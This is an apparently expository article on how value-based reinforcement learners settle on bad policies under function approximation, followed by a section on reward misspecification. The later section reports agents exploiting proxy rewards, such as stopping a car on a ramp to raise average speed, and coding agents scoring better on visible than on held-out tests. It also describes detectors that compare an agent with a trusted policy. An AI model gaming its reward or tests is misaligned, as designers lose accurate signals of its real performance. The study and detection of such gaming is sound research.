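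Another idea is to make the policy respond smoothly to the values. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* describes an earlier proof that a form of SARSA converges to a fixed point if the policy changes gently enough as the values change. This removes the oscillation, but the policy at the fixed point can still be bad. Suppose the agent in the worst-case task chooses by softmax, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the two estimates. The estimate for left is always higher by 1, so the agent settles on going right with probability 1/(1 + e), about 0.27, and earns 0.54 on average. Similarly, Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning*, give a condition under which linear Q-learning converges to a unique point, and an example that meets the condition but still yields a suboptimal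 policy.

Young and Sutton suggest that fitting the values under a fixed distribution of states might reduce the problem, although a fixed distribution can limit how well the agent performs. The result depends on the distribution chosen. Weighting all states equally in the worst-case task again gives 1.5 for left and 0.5 for right. If B counts three times as much as E and C three times as much as D, the estimates become 0.75 for left and 1.25 for right, and the agent goes right. The ratio has to be above two for this to happen. These weights work because they favour the two states the agent compares at A. In a large task, a designer would rarely know which states those are.

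In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025), Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues introduce Reliable Policy Iteration, which changes the fitting step so that estimates never fall from one round to the next and never exceed the current policy's true values, even for states the policy doesn't visit. The agent's performance therefore can't drop below its estimates. In a simulated inventory problem, it earned more than two other methods whose estimates were closer to the true returns, which suggests that in practice, too, more accurate values don't always lead to better choices. But the method doesn't solve the worst-case task. The agent still goes left, because the shared estimate for C and D can't exceed D's true value of −1, while the one for B and E can reach B's true value of 0. Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can stagnate when the approximator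 offers no safe improvement.

Monte Carlo policy gradient, also called REINFORCE, avoids the problem. It adjusts the policy directly, following an unbiased estimate of how the expected return changes with the policy's parameters, so the best representable policy is always a fixed point, although learning can also get stuck in a local optimum. Its updates are noisier, and reducing that noise is the main reason Young and Sutton give for continuing to use value-based methods.

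### From dynamic programming to DQN

Ordinary learning changes the values and the policy a little at a time, so it might behave better than approximate policy iteration, which makes large, exact steps. Young and Sutton tested three learning algorithms on the tasks, with the same shared parameters and 30 runs each. One was Q-learning with ε = 0.05. The other two were actor-critic methods, which learn an explicit policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic). One critic learned from complete returns and the other bootstrapped.

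All three algorithms consistently converged to the worse policy in the worst-case task. Q-learning at first moved towards the better policy, then dropped suddenly to the worse one as its estimates became more accurate for the states it was visiting. In the two-policy task, runs of every algorithm split between the two policies, although some runs with the bootstrapping critic seemed to reach neither. In the oscillating task, Q-learning kept switching, while both actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of left and right that made the two look about equally good.

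The next experiment used DQN, with a small neural network in place of the shared parameters. Each of the five states had its own range of inputs on a line, so in principle a network could tell them all apart. But this network had two hidden units, and the ranges were arranged so that it could distinguish the three states on either path but not all five at once. To fit the right path it had to treat B like E, and to fit the left path it had to treat C like D.

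DQN with four hidden units learned to perform well on every task, though very slowly on the worst-case one. With two hidden units, it usually converged to the inferior policy in the worst-case task, but in 7 of the 30 runs it valued both actions about equally and kept switching. It also kept switching in the oscillating task. In the two-policy task, many runs first approached the inferior policy, but every run eventually reached the better one. Young and Sutton could not say whether DQN escapes such fixed points in general or only did so because of their set-up.

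The experiments show that the problem isn't confined to shared tables, but the network had only two hidden units, far fewer than a practical one, and doubling its size fixed the problem. Young and Sutton note that an Atari game typically takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the parameters of a leading agent at the time could take up more than 4,000 kilobytes. They still expect agents to face worlds much larger than their networks, and say that even a large network never fits its values perfectly in practice. This is a plausible argument rather than a measured result.

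Two other results suggest that limited capacity is not the only cause of these failures. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) considers linear approximators that can represent the true action values exactly. With more than one parameter and a smoothed form of ε-greedy exploration, the equation that linear Q-learning is meant to solve can still have several solutions. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) reports a neural-network agent that could balance a pole from every starting state after 18 rounds of training but failed completely after the 19th. It attributes the failure to the network smoothing over jumps in the true action values between nearly identical states.

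### Delusional bias

Q-learning has a related weakness that does depend on bootstrapping. It computes its targets as if the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. With function approximation, the agent may be unable to take all of these actions, because no single setting of the parameters makes every one of them greedy. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, call the resulting error delusional bias.

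Their example has four states in a row and two actions, called "continue" and "stop" here. Continuing leads to the next state and earns nothing, except in state 4, where it earns 2 and ends the episode. Stopping ends the episode with nothing, except in state 1, where it earns 0.3 and has a one in ten chance of sending the agent to state 4. Continuing all the way earns 2.

The approximator has two parameters, x and y:

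| State | Estimate for continuing | Estimate for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8x | y |
| 2 | 0.8x | 0 |
| 3 | −x | 0 |
| 4 | −x | y |

The agent continues in state 2 only if x is positive and in state 3 only if x is negative, so no greedy policy can continue in both. The best available greedy policy stops in state 1 and continues in state 4 if it gets there, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Setting x = −2 and y = 0.5 produces this policy and gives the correct values for both choices.

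Q-learning doesn't stay there. With x = −2, continuing in state 3 looks worth 2, so the target for continuing in state 2 is also 2. Raising the state 2 estimate means raising x, which lowers the estimates for continuing in states 3 and 4, including the one that set the target. With ε = 0.5, the agent settles at about x = −0.235 and y = 0.279. In state 4, continuing now looks worth 0.235 and stopping 0.279, so the agent stops and gives up a guaranteed reward of 2. Its policy is worth 0.3, while an agent that skips the conflicting updates learns the policy worth 0.5.

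Young and Sutton regard this as closely related to their own examples. In both cases, fitting one estimate distorts another that the greedy choice relies on. But in their tasks only one choice matters, and the agent can represent either option. Fixing the worst-case task would therefore require separate estimates for each policy, as well as a check that the agent's assumed actions are compatible.

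Lu and colleagues propose something close to keeping separate estimates. Their algorithm stores several values for each action, labels each value with the choices it depends on, and discards combinations that no greedy policy can carry out. In small grid worlds with random features, ordinary methods produced a policy worth zero in 19 of 20 trials, while the new algorithm came close to the optimum. But the algorithm is impractical for large problems because it must track too many combinations.

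Some evidence suggests that delusional bias occurs in full-sized networks. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi et al., 2020) added a penalty to DQN that discourages it from contradicting the action choices behind its own targets. With the best penalty weight chosen for each game, DQN improved in 16 of 19 Atari games. With one fixed weight, it improved in 11, not much better than chance. *ConQUR* also took trained DQN networks for 59 games and retrained only the last layer, using the penalty and a search over alternative action choices. Compared with a baseline that retrained as many networks without the penalty, scores rose by at least 10% in 16 games and fell by more than 1% in 8. The baseline used the same learned features, so better features can't explain these gains. The evidence is still indirect, because a penalty can improve learning for reasons unrelated to delusion.

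Lu and colleagues argue that larger networks can't remove the bias, because any approximator of finite capacity has some combination of choices it cannot express. This is true, but the combination also has to matter for the task, and nobody has shown how often it does.

### When wrong values still give good behaviour

An agent can choose the best action even when its value estimates are badly wrong, as long as they rank that action highest. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) studies when this happens.

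They begin with a bandit, a task with a single state in which each action, or arm, pays a reward. Suppose the two arms pay 20 and 18, but the agent's model has one parameter θ and assumes that they pay 3θ and θ. Fitting only the first arm gives θ = 6.7, fitting only the second gives θ = 18, and fitting any mixture of data gives a value in between. If the agent has mostly tried the second arm, its estimate for the first may exceed 50. Whatever the value of θ, at least one prediction is off by 8.5 or more, although the arms differ by only 2. The agent still always chooses the better arm, because θ is always positive and 3θ is therefore larger than θ.

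The condition is that the fitted model must rank the best arm first, however often the agent has tried each arm. For a linear model with d parameters, it's enough to fit the model exactly to each set of d arms whose features determine the parameters and check that the best arm ranks first each time, because every other fit is a weighted average of these. If the condition holds with some margin, an ε-greedy agent whose exploration rate falls as 1/√t loses a total reward that grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, so its average loss per round goes to zero.

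The same model can fail badly outside this region. If the arms give rewards of 5 and −1, fitting the first alone gives θ = 1.67 and fitting the second alone gives θ = −1. When θ is negative, the model ranks the second arm first. An agent that starts by mostly choosing the second arm will keep choosing it, as long as its exploration rate stays below 1/8. As in the two-policy task, the bad policy is stable because it generates the data that support it.

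For tasks with several steps, Banerjee and Gopalan study fitted Q-learning, which fits a separate set of values for each step, working backwards from the last. The condition now applies to every step. Whenever the values for the next step put the best action first in every state, the fit for the current step must do so too. If this holds with some margin, the greedy policy is very likely to be optimal with enough data, however wrong the values are.

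An error in the size of a value at one step can make the agent rank actions wrongly at the step before. Suppose one action earns 1 more now than another but leads to a state worth 8 less. If the approximator ranks all the later actions correctly but shrinks the differences between their values to a tenth, the loss of 8 is estimated as 0.8, and the agent takes the wrong action.

The guarantee for several steps also assumes that a fixed policy collects the data. Young and Sutton's examples depend on the policy changing, because each change alters which states the agent fits well. The bandit result allows the data to shift, since it covers every sampling distribution, but bandits have no later states whose values the agent could misjudge. Neither result therefore covers a DQN agent that gathers its own data as it learns. Checking the condition directly also requires knowing the best action in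 every state, and a designer who knew that would not need to train the agent.

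## Predicting where Q-learning will settle

In a small enough task, a designer can work out in advance whether Q-learning will find the best policy, settle on a bad one or keep switching between policies. The method comes from Gopalan and Thoppe's analysis, also circulated as *Does DQN Learn?*. It applies to linear function approximation, in which each state-action pair has a fixed list of numbers, its features φ, and its estimated value is the sum of those features weighted by θ, which learning adjusts. Richard Sutton's 1999 list of open questions in reinforcement learning began with the behaviour of SARSA in this setting.

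### Regions and target points

Many settings of the weights lead to the same greedy policy. These settings form a region, and the regions of all the greedy policies together fill the space of possible weights.

As long as the weights stay in one region, the agent's behaviour does not change, and neither does its on-policy distribution. The expected update is then linear in θ:

b − Aθ, where b = average of φr and A = average of φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ

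Here φ′ stands for the features of the next state and the greedy action there, and the averages are over the states and actions the agent visits. The update is zero at θ = A⁻¹b, the region's target point. If the target point lies inside its own region, learning can settle there and the policy is stable. If it lies outside, the weights move towards it until they cross a border, where the greedy policy changes and so do A and b.

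A task with one state and one weight shows what can happen. Suppose an agent chooses forever between working and resting, and estimates the value of working as 2θ and of resting as θ. It prefers to work when θ is positive and to rest when θ is negative. Let γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, so the agent takes its preferred action 90% of the time. If it prefers to rest, then

A = 0.9 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.1 × 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.75

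b = 0.9 × (reward for resting) + 0.1 × 2 × (reward for working)

The same calculation for an agent that prefers to work gives A = 1.8. The outcome then depends on the two rewards:

| Reward for working | Reward for resting | Target point when the agent prefers working | Target point when it prefers resting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.94 | −0.93 | Either policy is stable |
| −1 | −2 | −1.11 | −2.67 | Always rests, which is worse |
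| −1 | 1 | −0.94 | 0.93 | Switches forever |

When the reward is 1 for working and −1 for resting, an agent that starts out resting keeps resting unless the exploration rate ε is above 2/3. When the rewards are −1 and −2, both actions have negative values, so θ has to be negative. The estimated value of working, 2θ, is then lower than that of resting, θ, even though working is better.

### What happens at a border

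When the rewards are −1 for working and 1 for resting, each region's target point lies in the other region. The weight therefore moves towards zero from both sides, and the update abruptly reverses direction when the weight crosses zero.

An ordinary differential equation can't describe this. Gopalan and Thoppe show why with a number that moves at velocity −1 when it is positive and +1 otherwise. If the steps get smaller over time, the number settles at zero. But the corresponding differential equation has no solution that starts at zero. A solution couldn't stay there, because its velocity at zero is +1, and it couldn't rise, because any positive value would send it back down.

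A differential inclusion solves this by allowing a set of speeds at each point instead of a single one. At zero, the set contains every weighted average of the speeds on either side, which is every speed from −1 to +1. This includes a speed of 0, so the number can stay at zero, and zero becomes an attractor.

In the work-and-rest task, the weight's update at zero is −1.7 if the agent prefers to work and +0.7 if it prefers to rest. The two updates cancel if it prefers working in 29% of updates. The weight then stays close to zero while the greedy policy keeps switching, which Gopalan and Thoppe call a sliding mode. The agent rests two thirds of the time and earns 1/3 per step on average. An agent with the same exploration rate that always preferred resting would earn 0.8.

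### The theorem and its conditions

Gopalan and Thoppe prove that this kind of differential inclusion covers every long-run outcome of linear Q-learning and SARSA with ε-greedy exploration. Their conditions are, in words:

- Under every ε-greedy policy, the agent can reach every state from every other, and its visit frequencies settle down to fixed values.
- Rewards and features are bounded, and no feature is redundant.
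- The learning rates meet Watkins and Dayan's conditions.
- In every region, the expected update brings the weights closer to that region's target point.

The weights then stay bounded with probability 1 and converge to a set in which a solution of the differential inclusion can remain forever, returning arbitrarily close to where it started. Such a set may be a single point or a cycle. The last condition follows from the first for SARSA but may fail for Q-learning, in which case the result covers only runs in which the weights stay bounded.

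The theorem applies to a simplified learner that draws each state from the long-run distribution of its current policy, as a stand-in for DQN's replay buffer. The theorem narrows down the possible outcomes but doesn't show that learning reaches all of them. Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, warn that allowing averages at the borders can add resting points and cycles that the actual algorithm never settles on.

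### One start, three endings

Gopalan and Thoppe ran a small version of DQN on a task with two states and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. It used a replay buffer and a target network, but replaced the neural network with a linear approximator with two weights. One setting of the weights gave the true action values exactly. Three runs started from the same weights, whose greedy policy was already optimal. One run ended at the optimal policy, another ended at a worse one, and the third kept switching between two other policies.

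The published transition probabilities, rewards and features are enough to calculate each policy's return and target point:

| Greedy action in state 1 and state 2 | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 | Whose region contains the target point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (optimal) | 2.58 | 1.91 | Its own |
| 2 and 2 | 0.39 | −0.55 | Its own |
| 1 and 1 | −1.34 | −1.52 | That of "1 and 2" |
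| 1 and 2 | −2.38 | −2.76 | That of "1 and 1" |

Runs settled on the two policies that contain their own target points. Under the other two, the weights move back and forth across their shared border, so the run that kept switching was alternating between the two worst policies. Gopalan and Thoppe also found a resting point on another border, but it is unstable, and random variation in the updates pushes the weights off it. Runs probably left the optimal region because the first updates used very large learning rates.

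In another task with two states and two actions, every run converges to the worst of the four policies. Its returns from the two states are −4.36 and −1.86, compared with −0.34 and 0.72 for the best policy. All four target points lie in the worst policy's region, so an agent that starts with the best policy moves towards the worst one as it learns. Young and Sutton had found the same outcome in tasks that end after a few steps, and this example extends it to a discounted task that never ends.

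### Checking a task in advance

For each greedy policy, the designer calculates how often the agent would visit each state and action, counting exploratory moves, and uses these frequencies to compute A, b and the target point A⁻¹b. If the greedy policy at the target point is the same as the starting policy, learning can settle on it. If two neighbouring policies have target points in each other's regions, the agent may switch between them.

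*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) applies the same reasoning to several ε-greedy Q-learners that share an environment. If their value estimates solve all their Bellman equations at once, and each learner has a single best action in every situation, the solution is stable. Small changes to the estimates then leave every greedy action the same, so the update remains linear and returns the estimates to the solution.

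The result of the check depends on both the algorithm and the task. In another of Gopalan and Thoppe's examples, Q-learning moves to a target point inside a region, while SARSA ends up on a border with the same features and rewards. The check is also inconclusive if a target point lies exactly on a border, as both target points do in Gordon's SARSA example. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that the weights in Gordon's example converge to a point that depends on the run, even though the policy may keep switching.

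Checking every policy is feasible only in small tasks, since 20 states with two actions each allow about a million greedy policies. But to test whether one policy will last, a designer needs only that policy's target point. The designer can fix the policy, both for collecting data and for choosing the next action in the learning targets, and train until the values stop changing. If the greedy policy under those values is still the fixed policy, more training of the same kind is unlikely to change it.

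For neural networks, the update is no longer linear within a region, so this method doesn't give a list of target points. In their slides for *Does DQN Learn?*, Thoppe and Gopalan quote 2024 experiments by Patterson and colleagues, who saw rare but catastrophic DQN failures in nearly every domain they tested. In a task called Cliff World, some agents stayed in a corner indefinitely, and others learned to jump off the cliff immediately. These failures look like traps, but the quoted results don't establish their cause.

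### Why a table has no traps

In tabular Q-learning, each state-action pair has its own parameter. The expected change in an estimate is how often the agent visits that pair, multiplied by the gap between the estimate and its Bellman target. Changing the greedy policy affects how fast each estimate moves, but it can't create a trade-off between estimates.

The region check leads to the same conclusion. With a table, a region's target point is the true action values of its greedy policy. If a policy is greedy with respect to its own true values, it's optimal, so only optimal policies can pass the check. Borders can't trap the agent either, because Gopalan and Thoppe prove that the largest error in the table shrinks in every region and under every weighted average of neighbouring updates. It falls at least as fast as

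e^(−p(1 − γ)t)

where p is the frequency with which the agent visits its least-visited state and action, and t is the sum of the learning rates so far.

The bound can shrink very slowly. If p is one in 10,000 and γ is 0.95, it takes about 139,000 units of t to halve, or 1.4 million updates at a learning rate of 0.1. A tabular agent can therefore look trapped for a very long time, as Jueng's agent did when the nearby pit gave a reward of +5.

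When states share parameters, the visit frequencies also determine which errors remain after fitting. Each policy then has a target point that depends on the data the policy generates, and a bad policy can generate data that support it.

### Several resting points in double Q-learning

Approximation errors can create additional points where Q-learning settles, even without shared parameters. Q-learning takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, so it tends to overestimate values. Double Q-learning corrects this by keeping two sets of estimates, choosing the action with one and reading its value from the other, but this makes it underestimate instead. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu et al., 2021) shows that the underestimation can leave an agent near a bad policy.

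Their example has two states and γ = 0.99. In state 1, every action pays 1 and leads back to state 1, which is therefore worth 100. In state 0, the agent can stay and earn 1.1, or move to state 1 and earn 1. Staying forever is worth 110. To imitate approximation error, Ren and colleagues add random noise between −1 and 1 to each new estimate. An approximate fixed point is then a set of values that an update leaves unchanged on average, and the example has three:

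| Estimated value of state 0 | Probability of choosing to stay |
|---|---|
| 100.16 | 62.2% |
| 101.16 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

At the lowest of these fixed points, the agent values staying only about 0.26 more than leaving. The noise often hides a difference that small, so the agent leaves 38% of the time. Because it leaves so often, the true value of state 0 is only 100.16, which keeps the difference small. Ren and colleagues prove that every such fixed point equals the true value of some randomised policy, so comparing the agent's estimates with its actual returns would not reveal the problem.

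On average, updates move the estimate towards 100.16 if it starts below 101.16, and towards 110 if it starts above. Noise can still push the estimate across 101.16, so Ren and colleagues compare the bad fixed points to saddle points. They also find several fixed points in clipped double Q-learning, a popular variant. To construct such examples, they require that a small change in a target can produce a larger change in the expected estimate. Standard Q-learning never meets this condition, but whether it can have several fixed points under the same noise remains open.

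### What guarantees exist now

Mehta and Meyn's *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (February 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to guarantee convergence for linear Q-learning. It replaces ε-greedy exploration with a softer rule, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise chooses by softmax, with the sharpness adjusted for the size of the weights. If ε is small enough and the softmax sharp enough, the weights stay within a fixed bound from any start, and the equation that linear Q-learning is meant to solve has at least one solution.

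These results do not establish whether learning converges or whether the solution is good. Mehta and Meyn prove convergence only for approximators with a single weight, and even then different runs may reach different solutions. With two weights, learning might cycle forever.

The counterexample uses two features, the true action values for the task and the true values for a different cost function. In a task with two states and two actions, this produces exactly two solutions, both stable. One is at or very near the correct values, and the other is close to the values for the wrong costs. The starting point was chosen so that runs would split about evenly between the two, and 500 runs of 5,000 steps from there did so. The average squared Bellman error, which a common alternative to Q-learning minimizes by gradient descent, also had two minima in this task.

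Completely random exploration removed the bad solution here, but Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains why. They also give a one-weight example in which a fixed exploration policy can leave the equation with no solution, or with two solutions and some starting points from which the weight diverges. They advise training several times and keeping the policy that performs best. This helps if the runs end in different places and the reward is correct, but with a faulty reward it selects the run that exploited the reward most successfully.

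A target network can affect whether learning reaches a fixed point. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) studies an idealised version in which the agent fits its values completely to targets from frozen weights before updating those weights. If the errors shrink under every possible sequence of greedy policies, there is only one fixed point and learning converges to it from any start. But *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) shows that this procedure and ordinary linear Q-learning have the same fixed points, although one may converge where the other doesn't. So freezing the targets does not in itself remove a bad fixed point.

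For neural networks, *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023) analyzes the convergence of DQN with ε-greedy exploration. The linear examples above suggest that any such convergence guarantee must rely on conditions that rule out similar traps.

Results are stronger when action values are stored in a table. Monte Carlo optimistic policy iteration estimates action values from the returns of complete episodes and makes its policy greedy again after each episode. Whether it always finds the best policy has been an open question for three decades. Earlier proofs required the agent to update every combination of state and action equally often, or relied on special conditions such as a discount factor below 1/2. In June 2026, Oliviers and Vinnicombe proved that it's enough to update the actions within each state equally often, provided that every combination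 keeps some minimum chance of starting an episode. The agent can then visit some states far more often than others. In chess, for example, an agent can't sample all of the roughly 10⁴⁵ positions evenly, but it can easily choose evenly among the legal moves in one position.

The proof works because updating actions equally often makes the comparison between them fair. Without noise, an action can overtake the current favourite only if it is at least as good under the current policy, so each such change is an improvement. Oliviers and Vinnicombe then show that noise can't prevent these improvements forever. The proof covers a version of Q-learning that learns only from the first state and action of each episode, which wastes data but lets the designer control the update frequencies.

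Oliviers and Vinnicombe report that, without equal updates, learning from complete returns can converge to suboptimal solutions in experiments, even with a table. This can happen if the agent updates its preferred actions much less often than the others. Q-learning, which bootstraps, has a guarantee for tables that does not require equal updates, so the choice between complete returns and bootstrapping matters. Oliviers and Vinnicombe expect their result to extend to sufficiently rich function approximators but have not proved it. The extension would not cover approximators as coarse as those in Young and Sutton's tasks.

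### How policy-gradient learners get stuck

REINFORCE and similar policy-gradient methods don't get stuck because of distorted value estimates, but they can still spend a very long time on a mediocre policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for language models, which generally learn from rewards by policy gradient.

Their model has one prompt and a finite set of possible outputs. The policy gives each output a score and turns the scores into probabilities by softmax. If the outputs share no features, the score of output y changes at the rate

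π(y) × [r(y) − average reward]

where π(y) is the output's current probability. A good output that the model rarely produces therefore gains very slowly.

Suppose the best output earns 1 and starts with a probability of 1%, a middling one earns 0.8 and starts at 10%, and the rest earn −1. The average reward is −0.8. The best output's score grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018 and the middling output's at 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, about nine times as fast. The middling output soon takes up most of the probability. The average reward is then close to 0.8, and both scores barely change.

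Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. Giving the middling output the lowest possible reward avoids the delay, so an error in the reward can speed up learning. Learning may also never reach the best output if its features are opposed to those of the middling output. If their features are similar, the middling output can be harmless.

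To test the idea, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. But in some further experiments, the model learned both instructions with partial credit and failed without it. The theory assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and a simple policy, so it doesn't show which reward design will work in a given case.

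The same delay can occur when the reward is faulty. If an exploit earns a moderate proxy reward and the model already produces it often, training can stall on the exploit even though the intended behaviour earns a higher proxy reward.

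## Detecting exploitation in a trained agent

An agent that has thoroughly learned an exploit has excellent training curves. Its proxy return is high, its value estimates are stable and its loss is small, because it has learned the correct values for the reward it trained on. An agent stuck on the worse path in Young and Sutton's tasks also appears to have converged, with no prediction error in the states it visits. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these algorithms can converge to suboptimal policies without any diagnostic sign.

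### Why a small Bellman error proves little

DQN's loss measures how far each value estimate lies from its target. Without sampling noise, this gap is the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy it is

B(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of [ r + γQ(s′, a′) ]

where a′ is the policy's next action. Whether the estimates are accurate depends on something else, the value error Δ(s, a), which is the estimate minus the true value. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show how loosely the two are related. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so subtracting them leaves only the errors:

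B(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ × average of Δ(s′, a′)

Value errors in the same direction mostly cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, an agent that overestimates every value by 100 has a Bellman error of 1 everywhere. An agent whose estimates are off by only 1, up or down at random, also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1. If the average absolute Bellman error is 1 over the states and actions the policy visits, the average size of the value error can be anything from about 0.5 to 100.

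Missing data can completely hide errors in an agent's value estimates. Suppose state 0 leads to state 1 and every reward is zero, so both states are worth zero. The agent's data contain only the step from state 0 to state 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the agent values state 0 at 99 and state 1 at 100, the target for state 0 is 0.99 × 100 = 99. The Bellman error on the data is therefore zero, even though the value of state 0 is wrong by 99. The same would happen with any value for state 1, as long as the agent valued state 0 at 0.99 times that number. Only a step out of state 1 could expose the mistake. An agent that keeps to one route will have many gaps like this in its data.

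Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in simulated robots. They compared a method that minimises the Bellman error directly with one that, like DQN, fits its estimates to targets from a frozen copy. On a humanoid robot with slightly noisy data, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.53 and a value error equal to 69% of the average true value. The frozen-target method had a Bellman error of 138 and a value error of 3%. The frozen-target method's training loss was no better than the Bellman error as a guide to accuracy.

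Among value functions trained by the same algorithm, the Bellman error closely tracked the value error on data from the policy itself, so an unusually high loss in a familiar set-up is worth investigating. But even perfectly accurate values would only show that the agent can predict its proxy return, which an agent that goes in circles may do very well. To detect an exploit, the designer has to measure something that is not in the reward.

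### Pan and colleagues' experiment

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the founding experiment on this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four environments, then scored the agents on an intended reward they were not trained on. The environments were a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars, a simulated COVID outbreak, the Atari game *Riverraid* and a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin.

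| Environment | Proxy reward | Did intended return fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises health costs too little | No | – |
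| COVID | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| *Riverraid* | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin | Rewards low medical risk instead of low cost | Yes | No |

These results come mainly from varying the size of the agent's neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. In five of the nine cases, larger networks had higher proxy return and lower intended return. In four of those five, the intended return dropped sharply at some threshold size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The rewards have different units, so the drops can't be combined into a single effect size.

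The clearest case is the traffic merge, where the designers want short commutes but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learn to merge the self-driving car smoothly, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger networks learn to stop the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway no longer have to slow down. This raises the average speed, but the cars on the ramp are stuck and the average commute gets longer.

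Whether two of the other results count as failures depends more on how one defines the intended reward. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions are politically costly. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. At the assumed prices of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, a treatment costs more overall if it uses more than about 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevents, though a patient who could afford the insulin might still prefer that treatment.

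Pan and colleagues also varied three other kinds of capability. In *Riverraid*, under the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, longer training first raised the intended return and then lowered it. Larger networks had not lowered it under that proxy, so a test that varied only network size would have missed the problem. The other two changes were finer control of acceleration in the traffic simulation and more testing in the COVID simulation, which gave the agent better information. In both cases, the proxy return stayed about the same while the intended return fell, although only slightly for COVID.

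A strong correlation between the two rewards didn't prevent any of this. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 episodes, once early in training and once at the point with the highest proxy return. The correlation usually fell with training but stayed high, and was negative only when average speed replaced commute time.

Pan and colleagues used PPO for traffic and COVID, SAC for insulin and IMPALA for *Riverraid*. All three algorithms learn an explicit policy, so none of these agents is value-based in the sense used here. SAC also learns action values, but it doesn't simply take the action with the highest value. Sudden changes seem at least as likely in a greedy agent, whose behaviour switches whenever a different action's estimated value becomes the highest, but Pan and colleagues didn't test this.

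Later work supports the basic finding. Laidlaw and colleagues reused the traffic, COVID and insulin environments and found proxies that correlated well with the intended reward under an ordinary base policy. Training on these proxies broke the correlation and produced policies with a lower intended return than the base policy.

The trend with capability is less general. *SpecBench* (2026) tests coding agents on visible and held-out tests. It reports that nearly all models did well on the visible tests, and that stronger models had a smaller gap between the two scores, though never zero. One plausible reason for the difference is that a stronger language model is better at working out what a written specification means. A traffic controller has no specification to read, so extra capability can only improve its score on the proxy.

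### Comparing an agent with a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues also proposed a way to catch exploits when nobody can observe the intended reward. It needs a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best. They used small and medium-sized networks, since these had reasonable intended returns. The detector works as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy for several episodes, 5 in traffic and 32 in the COVID simulation.
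2. At regular intervals, take the state the unknown policy has reached and work out how likely each policy would be to choose each action there.
3. Measure the distance between the two distributions.
4. Combine the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range.
5. Flag the policy if its score exceeds a threshold.

One of the distance measures is the Hellinger distance, which for a finite set of actions is

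½ Σ [√p(a) − √q(a)]²

If the trusted policy brakes with probability 0.1, the unknown policy brakes with probability 0.9, and both otherwise keep going, the distance between them is 0.4. Two policies that never choose the same action have a distance of 1. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with the average of the two.

To test the detectors, one of the researchers used each policy's intended return to label it acceptable or problematic, and left out the ambiguous ones. The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a random problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a random acceptable one, so random guessing gives 50%. The F1 score combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that are flagged.

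| Task | Policies (problematic) | AUROC, mean Jensen–Shannon | AUROC, mean Hellinger | AUROC, range of Hellinger | Best F1 | F1 from flagging every policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merge, speed measured only nearby | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% | 0.818 | 0.720 |
| Merge, speed instead of commute | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% | 0.842 | 0.467 |
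| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| COVID, political costs ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% | 0.923 | 0.632 |

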